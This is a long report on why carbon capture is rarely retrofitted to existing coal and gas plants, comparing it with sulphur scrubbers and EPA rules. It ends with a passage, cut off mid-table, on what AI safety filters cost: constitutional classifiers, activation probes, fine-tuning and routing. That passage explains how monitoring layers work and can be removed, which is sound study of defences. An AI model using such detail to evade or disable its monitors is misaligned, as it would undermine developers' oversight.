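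| Power cost with capture ($/MWh) | 87 | 108 | 59 | 68 |
| Cost per tonne avoided ($) | 71 | 63 | 84 | 81 |

Capture costs about 11% less per tonne of CO2 in a new coal plant than in a retrofitted one, and 4% less for gas. The new coal plant still loses energy to capture, but its designers compensate with a larger boiler, which burns 28% more coal than the existing plant's to deliver the same 650 MW.

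The engineering advantage of a new plant comes mostly from the turbine. In a retrofit, the low-pressure section was built for a full flow of steam and runs inefficiently on what is left after capture. Designers of a new plant can make that section smaller, though for the gas plant this saves only 4 or 5 MW. Installation is also easier in a new plant. Schmitt and colleagues estimate that equipment for a gas plant costs 9% more as a retrofit, because crews have to work around existing pipes and machinery. The premium for coal is 10%.

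An owner choosing between the two might still prefer the retrofit. Capture adds slightly more to the cost of running an old plant, but the old plant is already paid for, so its electricity costs $87 per MWh, against $108 from the new coal plant.

Published costs per tonne can make a retrofit look cheaper than a new plant. Schmitt and colleagues report $72 for the gas retrofit and $81 for the new gas plant, but they note that the two calculations differ. For a retrofit, they assume the owner replaces the lost electricity at a market price of $30 per MWh, and they count no emissions from that replacement power. Applying this method to the coal retrofit lowers its cost from $71 to about $50 a tonne. If the replacement power came from another coal plant without capture, much of the climate benefit would disappear.

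### How many years are left

Thirty years is a long time for a plant that may already be forty years old. The remaining life matters because the owner has to recover the cost of the equipment before the plant closes. With an interest rate *r* and *n* years of operation, the yearly payment is:

Yearly payment = cost × *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ)

Suppose the equipment costs $1 billion, about as much as Petra Nova, and the interest rate is 8%. The table uses Petra Nova's capacity of 1.4 million tonnes a year and the 1.18 million it averaged in its first three years.

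| Years of operation | Yearly payment | Cost per tonne at 1.4 million tonnes a year | Cost per tonne at 1.18 million tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $149 million | $106 | $126 |
| 12 | $133 million | $95 | $112 |
| 20 | $102 million | $73 | $86 |
| 30 | $89 million | $63 | $75 |

These figures cover only the equipment, not running costs. Cutting the life from 30 years to 10 adds $43 a tonne at full capacity. That is several times the $8 advantage that a new coal plant has over a retrofit in the NETL models. How long the old plant will last therefore matters much more than whether its designers planned for capture.

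An owner can extend the plant's life by rebuilding it, but that adds to the cost of the retrofit. SaskPower spent about 750 million Canadian dollars on capture at Boundary Dam 3 and another 440 million on modernising the old unit so that it would last long enough to justify the investment, according to Schlissel and Wamsted. The modernisation cost nearly 60% as much as the capture equipment. NETL's retrofit models do not include the cost of such a rebuild.

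Many American coal plants would have needed similar work. At the end of 2017, more than half of the country's coal capacity was over 40 years old, and only 14% was under 30. Owners have since closed many of the oldest plants, but the rest have aged. *Portfolio Insights* (Bashevkin, Christian and colleagues, 2024), a US Department of Energy report on capture at gas plants, assumes only 12 years of operation after the retrofit, the period over which an owner can claim the federal tax credit. That is probably closer to what an investor would assume.

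### Old, small and cramped plants

The model plant also has good pollution controls and room to build. To see how real plants differ, DiPietro, Nichols and colleagues (2009), in *Database and Model of Coal-fired Power Plants in the United States*, used maps and images to examine 290 coal plants individually. They had already excluded small and inefficient plants and those more than 25 miles from a possible storage site or an existing pipeline.

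The cost estimates depended on how hard it would be to fit the equipment in. A crowded site added up to 40% to the cost of the parts that must stand close to the turbine and chimney, and up to 30% for compressors and cooling towers, which can go further away. Some plants also needed better sulphur removal first, because sulphur dioxide damages the amine solution. This came to $88.5 million for one large unit without a scrubber, at Conesville in Ohio.

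Half of the capacity could capture carbon dioxide for an estimated $61 a tonne or less, and 90% for $80 or less. Equipment costs per tonne were low at large plants and varied widely at small ones, partly because some of the main vessels were assumed to cost the same at units of every size. The estimates also leave out permits and financing, but the ranking of plants is useful even if the dollar figures are too low.

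A more recent NETL study, *Retrofitting NGCC and PC Power Plants with Carbon Capture Technology*, by Hackett, Buchheit and colleagues, includes a sample scenario that adds capture to 505 American coal units. Of these, 343 also need equipment to remove nitrogen oxides, 246 need sulphur scrubbers, and 106 need dry cooling. The retrofits cost $593 billion and reduce the fleet's capacity from 227 to 161 GW.

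The average costs per tonne in that scenario aren't very consistent with each other, so the totals are a safer guide. Spreading the $593 billion over 30 years at NETL's financing rate gives about $60 for each ton captured, before running costs, compared with about $20 for the single model plant. The fleet's figure is higher mainly because the equipment costs the same however much a plant runs, and the fleet runs at only 40% of its full output after the retrofits, while the model plant runs at 85%.

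This is a serious problem for coal plants competing with cheaper gas, wind and solar power. Capture raises their running costs, so grid operators may use them less, which raises the cost per tonne again. A subsidy paid for each tonne can reverse this by making it worthwhile for the plants to run more.

A lack of water can rule out a site. Schlissel and Wamsted report that capture at least doubles a coal plant's water needs. The NETL model gives a smaller increase, about 58% per MWh, but even that could be too much in a dry region. Dry cooling saves water but needs more equipment.

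Costs also vary between sites for gas plants. Bashevkin and colleagues compared detailed design studies for five existing gas plants and found costs from $1.3 million to $2.3 million per megawatt, in 2023 dollars. The most expensive was Deer Park in Texas, where a congested site with little room for construction required a costlier design. The plant also supplies heat as well as power, which complicated the project. The retrofit premium at a difficult site can therefore be much larger than an average of 9% or 10%.

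### Nearer $150 than $100

Power Magazine reported that Jake Kramer of Ares Management, an infrastructure investor, told a conference panel in January 2026 that feasibility studies had underestimated the work needed to connect capture to an existing plant. Engineers have to make sure that a fault in the capture unit doesn't shut down the power plant, and Kramer said his own firm had underestimated how much time that takes.

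Getting equipment to the site can also be difficult. Absorber towers can be more than 300 feet tall. Building large sections in a factory is cheaper, but a plant's surroundings may prevent a contractor from delivering them. An old industrial site already has roads and power lines, but it can lose that advantage if the sections don't fit through. Ben Gurtler of ION Clean Energy, which develops capture technology, also cited height limits, scarce water and rules about visible plumes.

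Lenders also want a single contractor to promise a fixed price for the whole project. Contractors either refuse or charge a high premium for the risk. If the owner divides the work among several contractors, investors have to guarantee that they will finish the project even if it goes over budget. Owners may need to order some equipment before deciding to build, because waiting could stretch a project beyond ten years.

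Kramer estimated that developers now needed about $150 per MWh for low-carbon power from these projects. A year or so earlier, many had expected $100 to be enough. The $150 estimate is more than twice NETL's $68 for a new gas plant with capture, but it isn't directly comparable with NETL's figures because it comes from one investor and covers the full price of the power and its environmental value.

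Inflation explains some of the gap. *Cost and Performance Baseline for Fossil Energy Plants* (Bhattacharya, 2025) presents NETL's costs for new plants, updated from 2018 to 2023 prices. Construction costs per kilowatt rose by 23% for coal plants and by 29–35% for the type of gas plant in the table above. A 35% rise would add only about $7 per MWh to the cost of the new gas plant with capture, so most of the gap must have other causes. Financing, contractors' risk premiums and further price rises since 2023 are likely candidates.

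Before the update, NETL assumed that one set of capture equipment could treat all the exhaust from the largest gas plants. Bhattacharya reported that a single absorber would have to be uneconomically wide, so the new design uses two sets. In the update, estimated construction costs for those plants rose by 26% with capture and by only 10% without it. Schmitt and colleagues also assumed a single absorber for their largest retrofits, so their cost estimates for those retrofits are probably too low.

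Bashevkin and colleagues were more optimistic. Based on interviews with developers and engineers, they expected construction costs to fall by 25% and the cost of power by about 10% once the first few projects had been built. They didn't expect the steep declines seen in solar panels and batteries, because companies build tens or hundreds of capture plants rather than millions of identical units.

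### Did building it in solve the problem?

In the United States, new plants with capture did worse than retrofits. They should have done much better if the main obstacle were the difficulty of working around an old plant.

Southern Company proposed Kemper in 2008 as a new plant that would turn coal into gas, remove the carbon dioxide, and burn what was left. Capturing before combustion is easier in principle because the carbon dioxide is more concentrated. Southern expected to spend less than $3 billion and open the plant in 2014. By the time it gave up on coal gasification and capture in 2017, the project had cost $7.5 billion.

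Most of the trouble came from the gasification equipment, which Southern had tested only on a small scale. Three years after the plant began making electricity from natural gas, the gasifiers still didn't run reliably, according to Schlissel and Wamsted. Expected running costs, excluding fuel, rose from $51 million to $200 million a year. The gasification and capture systems would also have used 250 of the plant's 830 MW. Meanwhile, natural gas had become cheap, so Southern could make electricity there for much less by leaving the coal equipment off.

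Kemper didn't use amine scrubbing, so it is weak evidence against it. It is better evidence that built-in capture can still be optional. Southern had designed the whole plant around capture, but the turbines could run without it. When capture became too expensive, Southern dropped it and kept the power plant, much as NRG did when it shut Petra Nova's capture unit.

Duke Energy never installed capture at its Edwardsport plant in Indiana. Duke and its predecessor promoted the plant partly because gasification would make it cheaper to add capture later. The cost of the 618 MW plant rose from just under $2 billion to more than $3.5 billion. After it opened in 2013, Duke's head in Indiana said that capture was still too expensive and that no rule required it. The gasifiers were also unreliable. Duke had promised that the plant would produce about 82% of its maximum output on gasified coal, but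 it produced 41% in its first five years.

FutureGen, a partnership between the US government and industry, didn't reach construction. The government announced it in 2003 as a gasification plant with carbon capture that would cost about $1 billion, and cancelled it in 2008 when the estimate reached $1.8 billion, partly because of inflation. The Obama administration tried again in 2010 with FutureGen 2.0, which would have rebuilt an existing coal unit in Illinois to burn coal in oxygen. This project was a cross between a retrofit and a new build, and had the risks of both. Its estimate rose from $1 billion to $1.65 billion, and the government cancelled it in 2015.

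These projects combined capture with other unproven technology, which is tempting when designing a plant from scratch. A retrofit at least starts with a working power plant. Huaneng's Longdong project seems to have avoided the problem by attaching amine scrubbing to a conventional new coal plant, though it treats only part of one unit's exhaust.

### When a rule requires it

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to make capture standard in new coal plants by limiting them to 1,400 pounds of carbon dioxide per MWh of gross output. NETL's model coal plant emits 1,693 pounds, so a similar new plant would have to capture about 17% of its carbon dioxide. Existing plants were exempt, which is known as grandfathering.

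No company built a large coal plant under the rule, but this is weak evidence about whether the requirement was affordable, because cheap gas had already ended most interest in new American coal plants. The agency set a separate limit of 1,000 pounds for new gas plants that run most of the time. An efficient gas plant emits about 740 pounds without capture, so the rule required capture only in new coal plants.

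Interest has now moved to gas plants for data centres. Power Magazine counted at least 11 such plants announced in the United States and Canada by mid-2025, including some for a Meta campus in Louisiana and others planned by a joint venture involving Chevron. Announcing a gas plant does not commit a developer to capturing its emissions. Chevron said its plants were designed so that capture could be added later.

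Google agreed in October 2025 to buy most of the electricity from a planned 400 MW gas plant with capture in Decatur, Illinois. In Britain, BP and Equinor committed in late 2024 to building Net Zero Teesside Power, a gas plant of about 740 MW designed with capture from the start. Teesside is the better test of building capture in, because its owners have committed the money and it uses post-combustion capture on an ordinary type of gas plant. Until it starts operating, which is due in 2028, there is no large new gas plant with capture whose performance can be compared with a retrofit's.

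### Plants made ready for capture

A compromise between a retrofit and building capture in is a "capture-ready" plant, which has no capture equipment but leaves room for it. This is attractive because land and a few extra pipe connections cost much less than an absorber. It also lets a government approve a fossil-fuel plant now while keeping open the possibility of adding capture later.

Britain adopted this approach in 2009. A developer who wanted to build a power station of 300 MW or more had to show that:

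- there was enough space for capture equipment on or near the site;
- adding capture would be technically feasible;
- a suitable offshore storage area existed, with a feasible route to it;
- capture might reasonably become economic during the station's life.

Developers had to keep the space free, but the rule didn't oblige them to install anything.

After more than 16 years, none of the plants built under the rule has been fitted with capture. The coal and gas plants on the list that Power Magazine drew on in early 2026 are all outside Britain. The test was fairly small, because developers never built many of the gas stations that received permission, but the result is still poor.

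Preparing a plant for capture makes a later retrofit somewhat cheaper, but it doesn't give the owner a reason to retrofit. For NETL's model gas plant, the retrofit premium is about $50 million out of a construction cost of $601 million. Even if preparation removed that premium and recovered the 4 MW lost in the turbine, the owner would still have to spend about $550 million on the equipment and then pay to run it.

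Preparation may be worth more at a site that would otherwise become as cramped as Deer Park. Keeping land free is cheap and leaves a later owner room for capture, so the British rule could have been sensible even though nobody has used the space. But counting those plants as likely to have capture would have been a mistake.

England replaced the rule in February 2026 with a broader requirement called decarbonisation readiness, which also covers smaller plants and lets developers prepare to burn hydrogen instead. Developers still don't have to convert their plants.

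## Why were sulphur scrubbers fitted to old plants when carbon capture was not?

American power companies added sulphur scrubbers to old coal plants mainly because federal rules eventually limited the plants' sulphur dioxide emissions. Scrubbers also cost about a third as much as carbon capture per unit of electricity. No national limit on carbon dioxide has forced an existing American plant to install capture. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted a limit that would have done so in 2024, but repealed it in September 2026, more than five years before its deadline for installing capture.

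Scrubbers are a good comparison because, like carbon capture units, they sit between the boiler and the chimney, use some of the plant's power, and mostly benefit people who don't own the plant. In a wet scrubber, the common type, a limestone slurry sprayed through the flue gas absorbs the sulphur dioxide. About 60% of American coal capacity had scrubbers by 2011, so owners don't resist every expensive addition to an old plant. The equivalent figure for carbon capture retrofits worldwide is about 0.03%.

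### How American plants got their scrubbers

British utilities were scrubbing flue gas before the Second World War. *Control Technologies to Reduce Conventional and Hazardous Air Pollutants* (Staudt, 2011), a report for a group of north-eastern state air agencies, lists 1968 as the year the first American system started up. By 1971 American plants had three commercial scrubbers, and only one company sold them.

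That year EPA set its first sulphur limits for coal plants. By the late 1970s power companies had installed, started building or planned about 119 scrubbers, and CATF counts 16 companies selling them. But the limits applied only to units built after August 1971. Congress kept this division between old and new when it amended the Clean Air Act in 1977. Two years later EPA required new units to remove 70% to 90% of their sulphur dioxide, which in practice required a scrubber. Older units remained exempt unless their owners substantially modified them.

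Grandfathering spared owners the cost of altering plants that might soon close. It also made those plants less likely to close, because only the owners of new plants had to pay for scrubbers.

Utilities fought even the limits on new plants. *Alignment and Misalignment of Technology Push and Regulatory Pull* (Hart and Kallas, 2010), a history that draws on interviews with engineers and officials, describes a utility-funded advertising campaign that showed Washington covered in scrubber sludge. Utilities also argued in court that nobody had established how well scrubbers worked or how reliable they were. Their argument had merit, and EPA had substantially underestimated what the first scrubbers would cost to build, but the court upheld the limits. Once utilities realised they would have to comply, they had a reason to look for the cheapest way to do so, and by the mid-1970s their own research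 institute was working on scrubbers alongside EPA.

Hart and Kallas also explain why the industry had done so little beforehand. A utility that pays for research into a pollution control may strengthen the case for making it compulsory. Equipment makers want to prove that their products work, but they have to be careful not to annoy the utilities, which are their customers. The federal government ended up paying for much of the early testing.

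Old plants came under national sulphur limits only after Congress amended the law again in 1990, to deal with acid rain.

| Rule | Coal units it covered | What happened to scrubbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 limits | New units only | From 3 to about 119 installed, under way or planned by the late 1970s |
| 1979 limits | New units only | Effectively compulsory on new units |
| 1990 acid rain law, first phase | 265 old units | Some retrofits, but many owners changed coal instead |
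| Acid rain law, second phase (2000) | About 2,500 existing units | More retrofits |
| Clean Air Interstate Rule (2005) | Plants in 28 states and Washington, DC | About 60 GW added in 2008–2010 |

The acid rain programme used cap and trade. The government issued a limited number of tradable allowances, each permitting the emission of one ton of sulphur dioxide. An owner could install a scrubber, switch to coal with less sulphur, or buy more allowances. This flexibility lowered the cost of cutting pollution, but it also led owners to install fewer scrubbers. Hart and Kallas concluded that the switch to trading limited the market for new control technologies that the government had helped to develop.

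Scrubber capacity grew fastest with the Clean Air Interstate Rule, which tightened the limits in the eastern United States. Companies brought 60 GW of scrubbers online in three years, covering roughly a fifth of the country's coal capacity. That is about 75 times the coal capacity worldwide whose exhaust goes through carbon capture. Staudt notes that most companies began the work before EPA had finalised the rule. They evidently expected the rule to last. A court found it unlawful in 2008 but left it in force until EPA could write a replacement.

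By the end of 2012, 63.7% of the American coal fleet had scrubbers, according to EIA's *Coal-fired power plant operators consider emissions compliance strategies* (2014). That figure overstates retrofit uptake because it includes units built with scrubbers in the 1970s and 1980s. But few new coal plants opened between 2008 and 2010, so most of the 60 GW of scrubbers added in those years must have gone onto existing plants.

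Controls for nitrogen oxides have a similar history. One of them, selective catalytic reduction, was available for decades before American plant owners had much reason to buy it. It uses ammonia and a catalyst to turn these gases into nitrogen and water. An American invented it in 1957, and Japanese and European plants adopted it widely from the 1970s. The first large American coal unit to use it opened in 1993, and the first American retrofit followed in 1995. Then EPA told eastern states to make deep cuts, and the industry installed it on more than 96 GW of capacity between 2001 and 2005.

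### What a scrubber costs

EPA (2025), in its proposal to repeal the carbon rule, put the yearly cost of a scrubber at $14.80 per MWh for a 700 MW coal unit and $18.50 for a 300 MW unit, in 2019 dollars. Carbon capture adds about $50 per MWh to NETL's model coal plant, before any subsidy. The model plant's electricity costs $37 per MWh, so even a scrubber would add 40% to 50% to the cost of power from a similar plant without one.

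CATF reports that the cost of scrubbers fell by half over two decades while sulphur removal rose from 70% to over 95%. In a government-backed demonstration completed in 1995, a scrubber at the Bailly plant in Indiana removed 94% of the sulphur dioxide. It took up less space than earlier designs and cost about half as much to build. Modern scrubbers can remove 98%.

Most of this improvement came after the first rules, so it can't explain why companies started buying scrubbers. It may well explain why later rules could cover old plants without the same resistance. CATF expects capture costs to fall in the same way.

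Capture costs might fall, but halving them would still leave capture at about $25 per MWh, more than a scrubber costs today. The gap is also likely to last because a plant burning high-sulphur coal produces about 20 kg of sulphur dioxide per MWh, compared with more than 800 kg of carbon dioxide. The sulphur becomes either sludge, which can go to a landfill, or gypsum, which manufacturers buy for wallboard, so a scrubber doesn't need a pipeline or a deep aquifer.

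### China's scrubbers, installed and then switched on

China fitted scrubbers much faster than the United States did. In 2006 the government set a target of cutting national sulphur dioxide emissions by 10% in five years, and it held local officials and the big state-owned power companies responsible for meeting it. The share of coal capacity with scrubbers rose from about 14% in 2005 to more than 80% in 2010. Some of the scrubbers were on new plants, which China was building very rapidly, but many were retrofits.

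At first, many of the scrubbers were off. Running one takes electricity and limestone. An inspector could easily see that a plant had a scrubber, but not whether it had been running the night before. The government also let plants with scrubbers charge an extra 0.015 yuan per kWh, or about $2 per MWh, so an owner who installed a scrubber and left it idle could collect the premium and save the running costs.

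In 2007 the government began requiring plants to install monitors that continuously sent emissions data to the authorities. It withheld the premium for the time a scrubber was off and fined the worst offenders several times the withheld amount. Scrubber operation improved considerably after that, although some plants tampered with their monitors.

The Chinese programme shows that a government can get equipment onto hundreds of old plants in five years if it controls the owners and pays them. It also shows that a count of installations can be misleading, because the first rule and payment got scrubbers installed, but plants cleaned their exhaust only after the government introduced another rule and a different payment.

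### What captured carbon is worth to the owner

An owner with no legal duty to capture carbon dioxide needs a financial reason to do it. A carbon price can provide one by charging the owner for each tonne the plant emits. The United States has never had a national carbon price. The European Union has had a carbon market since 2005, but for most of its first 13 years the price was far below the cost of capture. The price has since risen to between about €60 and €100 a tonne. European power companies have responded mostly by burning less coal, and none of the commercial coal retrofits is in Europe.

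A plant can also sell the captured carbon dioxide to an oil company. This income was behind much of the early American interest in capture, but it makes a pollution control depend on the oil price, as happened at Petra Nova.

The main American incentive for carbon capture today is the Section 45Q tax credit. Congress created it in 2008 at $20 for each tonne of carbon dioxide stored permanently and $10 for each tonne used in oil production. It raised the rates in 2018 and again in 2022, when the rate for permanent storage reached $85 a tonne. Since 2025, new projects can claim the same $85 for oil production. Projects can claim the credit for their first 12 years of operation. The credit pays for tonnes stored rather than equipment installed, so it avoids the problem China had with idle scrubbers.

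NETL's models can be used to estimate whether the $85 credit is enough, assuming the owner pays off the equipment over the 12 years of the credit rather than over 30. At an interest rate of 8%, the shorter period adds about $11 a tonne for coal and $16 for gas. General inflation from 2018 to 2023 adds another 21%.

| Cost per tonne captured | Coal retrofit | Gas retrofit |
|---|---|---|
| NETL model, 30 years, 2018 prices | $52 | $73 |
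| Equipment paid off in 12 years | $63 | $89 |
| The same, in 2023 prices | $76 | $108 |
| Tax credit | $85 | $85 |

The credit falls more than $20 a tonne short of the cost for gas, which helps explain why developers in 2026 still wanted a customer willing to pay extra for low-carbon power. It looks sufficient for coal, but only if the plant runs at 85% of its maximum output all year. At 40%, closer to the recent American average, the cost in the last line of the coal column rises from $76 to more than $120.

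In 2025 EPA likewise estimated that capture would cost $53.70 per MWh even with the credit, nearly three times the $18.50 that the agency had previously accepted for scrubbers. It assumed that a coal plant would run at 40% of its maximum output, capture 75% of its carbon dioxide instead of 90%, and operate for three years after the credit expired.

The 40% assumption is debatable, because the credit would encourage owners to run their plants more. The credit would bring the model coal plant about $82 for every MWh sold, more than twice what its electricity cost before the retrofit. EPA's figure is reasonable for a plant that can't find buyers for its power, but probably too pessimistic as an average.

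Yet the higher credit has not led to any new coal retrofits in operation. These projects can take a decade and little time has passed since 2022, but some of the leading candidates have already run into trouble. Cleco, a Louisiana utility, abandoned Diamond Vault, a planned retrofit of a 600 MW unit, in 2024. TC Energy, a main sponsor of Project Tundra in North Dakota, has withdrawn. A bill in Congress to repeal the credit hasn't passed, but an investor who needs 12 years of payments has to take the possibility seriously.

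### The rule that never took effect

The Clean Air Act requires EPA to set limits that plants can achieve with the "best system of emission reduction" that has been "adequately demonstrated", taking cost into account. In 2015 the agency decided that the best system for existing plants included generating less power from coal and more from gas and renewables. The Supreme Court suspended this plan in 2016 and ruled in 2022 that EPA had exceeded its authority. The agency then turned to measures that owners could apply at the plant itself, the most effective of which was carbon capture.

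The resulting rule, which EPA finalised in April 2024, treated coal plants differently according to how long they would stay open, as Jenks and Dewey (2024), in *EPA's Final CO2 Standards for the Power Sector*, explain:

- Plants that would still be running in 2039 had to cut their emissions per MWh by 88.4% by January 2032, the reduction EPA expected from 90% capture.
- Plants closing between 2032 and 2039 had to achieve a 16% cut by 2030, which they could do by burning 40% natural gas.
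- Plants closing before 2032 were exempt.

The rule allowed owners to meet the limit by any method, but only carbon capture would let a coal plant keep burning mostly coal. New gas plants that ran more than 40% of the time also had to meet a limit that assumed 90% capture by 2032.

EPA proposed a carbon dioxide limit for existing gas turbines but left it out of the final rule. This grandfathered the country's largest source of electricity, much as old coal plants had been grandfathered in the 1970s.

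EPA exempted some coal plants because of the cost of installing equipment that would be used for only a short time. The exemptions also let owners avoid capture by promising to close their plants. By 2024 companies had already announced plans to close about half of the country's coal capacity before 2039. EPA expected the whole rule to avoid 1.38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2047, with net benefits of $320 billion to $370 billion.

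West Virginia and 24 other states sued on the day the rule was published, as did coal and electricity groups. After the change of administration, EPA proposed repeal in June 2025 and finalised it on 14 September 2026. The repeal took effect on 16 November, according to *Partial Repeal of the Carbon Pollution Standards*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. EPA (2026) estimated that the repeal would save up to $310 billion and argued that the old rule would have forced many plants to close early. On the same day the agency proposed to scrap its remaining carbon limits for power plants, including the 2015 standard for new coal plants.

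No federal rule forced owners of existing plants to cut carbon dioxide between 2015 and 2026, so waiting proved to be the right decision. The first plan never took effect, the Trump administration replaced it with a much weaker rule in 2019, a court struck that rule down in 2021, and the 2024 rule ended before anyone had to comply. Utilities had concluded that they needed scrubbers after losing in court in the 1970s, but in the 2010s they learned that they could avoid retrofits by waiting.

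### Had anyone demonstrated 90% capture?

EPA's main technical reason for the repeal was that nobody had adequately demonstrated 90% capture. Two years earlier, the agency had concluded from much of the same evidence that 90% capture was adequately demonstrated.

In its 2025 proposal, the agency pointed out that Boundary Dam 3 had never captured more than 63% of its carbon dioxide in any calendar year from 2015 to 2022. The equipment had removed 89.7% in a three-day test, but in normal use it treated at most about 75% of the exhaust. SaskPower later raised this to as much as 95%, with 87% capture from the gas treated. With the equipment available 85% of the time, that works out as:

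0.95 × 0.87 × 0.85 ≈ 70%

Petra Nova met its target for the gas it treated, but it treated only a 240 MW share of the exhaust from a 610 MW unit, so at full load it captured about 36% of the unit's emissions. EPA said that treating part of the exhaust may be easier, since operators can keep the flow steady while the plant's output rises and falls. Hot weather, dirty equipment and start-ups also lower the average capture rate over a year.

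EPA also made a legal argument. The law requires it to review standards for new plants at least every eight years, so EPA reasoned that a technology can't count as demonstrated today if it needs longer than that to reach the required performance.

The most detailed reply is the Clean Air Task Force and Natural Resources Defense Council's *Repeal of Greenhouse Gas Emissions Standards for Fossil Fuel-Fired Electric Generating Units* (2025), a formal comment on the proposal. They argued that treating part of the exhaust is a routine way to prove a pollution control, and that the results carry over to larger units. They also cited a newer project at Ravenna in Italy, where monthly capture rates stayed above 91.8% for the first eight months. That rate is encouraging, but the project is tiny, with a capacity of about 25,000 tonnes a year, and it cleans exhaust from a gas-treatment site rather than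 a power station.

Their better argument was that EPA had failed to consider weaker requirements. The agency treated the choice as 90% capture by 2032 or no requirement, and said lower capture rates were outside the scope of the repeal. But the Boundary Dam figures that count against 90% are fairly good evidence that something like 60% or 70% is achievable. A limit at that level, or a later deadline, would have been much easier to defend on the operating record.

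Industry groups mostly sided with EPA. Lutz and Lawrence (2026) reported in *EPA scraps Biden power plant GHG rules, moves to eliminate other standards* that the Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, supported repealing the capture-based standards. The US Chamber of Commerce argued that the 2024 rule was unlawful partly because it depended on infrastructure outside the plant. This objection has some force, because a coal plant's owner can install a capture unit but doesn't control whether a neighbouring state approves a pipeline. The United States has about 5,000 miles of carbon dioxide pipelines, but few are near coal plants, and South Dakota has barred pipeline companies from using compulsory purchase to get the land.

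EPA was right in 2025 that no commercial coal unit had captured 90% of its emissions over a full year. It is less clear whether the law demands that much. When EPA set the first sulphur limits in 1971, American plants had only three commercial scrubbers, and the court accepted tests, research and manufacturers' statements as enough evidence. Scrubbers might well have failed the test that EPA applied to carbon capture in 2025. But the 1971 limits applied only to new units, whose designers could plan for them, while the 2024 rule applied to plants that were already decades old.

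### One owner, two decisions

SaskPower chose carbon capture for one coal unit and rejected it for two others at the same power station. Comparing those decisions shows more clearly why a retrofit goes ahead than comparing scrubbers with carbon capture, because the two technologies differ in many ways.

The provincial utility had good reasons to continue after Boundary Dam 3. It had trained staff, a working pipeline and a buyer for the carbon dioxide. As a publicly owned company, it could also recover costs from its customers over many years. Canada also limits coal units above a certain age to 420 tonnes of carbon dioxide per GWh, less than half of what a coal plant normally emits, so an ageing unit had to add capture or eventually close.

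In July 2018 SaskPower announced that it would not retrofit Units 4 and 5, mainly because natural gas had become so cheap that replacing the units with gas-fired power would cost less than capturing their emissions. A new gas plant could comply with Canadian rules without carbon capture.

A second retrofit was probably getting cheaper at the time. Later in 2018 the International CCS Knowledge Centre estimated that capture at Shand, another SaskPower coal plant, would cost 67% less to build per tonne than at Boundary Dam 3. The Centre promotes the technology, and its figure came from a study rather than a contractor's price, so the true saving might have been smaller. SaskPower didn't retrofit Shand either.

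In 2025 the Saskatchewan government changed direction and told SaskPower to extend the lives of its coal units until nuclear power was available. Unit 3 is still SaskPower's only unit with capture, although longer lives ought to help the case for fitting it to others. The province has also disputed Ottawa's authority to close its coal plants, so the rule that once made SaskPower choose between capture and closure may no longer seem binding.

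SaskPower is only one company, and its decisions were partly political. Still, cheap gas explains its 2018 choice better than inexperience or the lack of a rule does.

### Cost, rules, revenue or substitutes?

Cost partly explains the difference, since capture is about three times as expensive as scrubbing, but it doesn't explain the timing of either. Owners of new plants began buying scrubbers in large numbers in the 1970s, when scrubbers were at their most expensive and least reliable. Owners of old plants waited decades while the price fell, then bought scrubbers for 60 GW of capacity in three years when a new rule was coming.

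Regulation fits the timing much better. Hart and Kallas argue that regulation is necessary for reducing greenhouse gases, while government research funding is only helpful. The Chinese record largely supports this. In both countries, the results also depended on what the rules covered. Limits on new plants led to scrubbers on new plants, and when China required plants to have scrubbers, they installed them but often switched them off.

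A rule still doesn't guarantee a retrofit, because the owner may have a cheaper way to comply. In the 1990s this was often switching to low-sulphur coal, and by 2012 it was often closing the plant. EPA had just limited mercury and acid gases from coal plants, and a scrubber was one of the main ways to comply. EIA found that 64.3% of coal capacity already had suitable equipment at the end of 2012. With gas cheap, owners planned to retire another 9.5% and add equipment to only 5.8%, even though the equipment was proven and cost far less than carbon capture. They were undecided about the remaining 20.4%.

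The same comparison is much worse for capture. In NETL's figures, power from a coal plant retrofitted with capture costs about twice as much as power from a new gas plant without capture. An owner who has to cut emissions and is free to build a new gas plant will usually do so, as SaskPower did.

Revenue can change this calculation and could in principle replace regulation. But the revenue has to be credible, and credibility was also an important factor in the American projects that Abdulla and colleagues studied. The 45Q credit now looks large enough for a busy coal plant, but the owner also has to believe that the credit will survive, that a pipeline will be built, and that the plant will find buyers for its power for 12 years. China's scrubber premium was small, but it came from a government that also owned most of the plants.

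These four explanations overlap, and with so few cases they are difficult to separate. A high cost makes substitutes more attractive, and a weak rule makes revenue more important. Regulation seems to best explain when owners act, and the price of substitutes seems to best explain whether they retrofit a plant or replace it. If the 2024 rule had survived, it would probably have led more coal plants to close than to install carbon capture.

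## What does a safety layer cost on a model already in use?

Adding a well-designed filter to a hosted AI model now takes about 1% more computing, down from about 24% for a similar filter a year earlier. For a large developer, computing is no longer the main cost. Filters also block harmless requests, which annoys paying customers, and specialists have to keep correcting the filters. Most of the figures from real traffic come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic is well funded, so its figures may not reflect what a typical developer would pay.

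### How the main layers work

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trains its classifiers from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about which content to allow and which to block. A language model writes example requests and replies of both kinds. Software translates and rephrases them to add variety, and the researchers use the results to train smaller language models as classifiers. If a new threat appears, they can edit the rules, generate new examples and train again.

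One classifier reads the user's request, and another reads the reply as the main model produces it. After every token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and the system cuts the reply off if that likelihood gets too high.

A probe does a similar job using calculations the main model has already made. Each layer of the model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations, and a simple probe computes a weighted sum of them to get a score for harm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many. But a probe requires access to the activations, which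 a company that builds its product on another developer's hosted model usually doesn't have.

That company can still add instructions to the text the model reads before each request. This needs no training, but the model may not follow the instructions.

Further fine-tuning changes the model itself. The developer needs suitable examples, a training run and a new round of tests, but each request then costs no more than before. However, *Safe Responses Matter* (Li and Zhan, 2026) points out that fine-tuning for safety can make a model less useful in general.

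Routing sends risky requests to a different model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that passed certain questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The user still gets an answer, but it may be worse.

| Layer | What the developer needs | Rough time to add | How to remove it |
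|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Rules, training examples, extra computing | Weeks | Change a setting |
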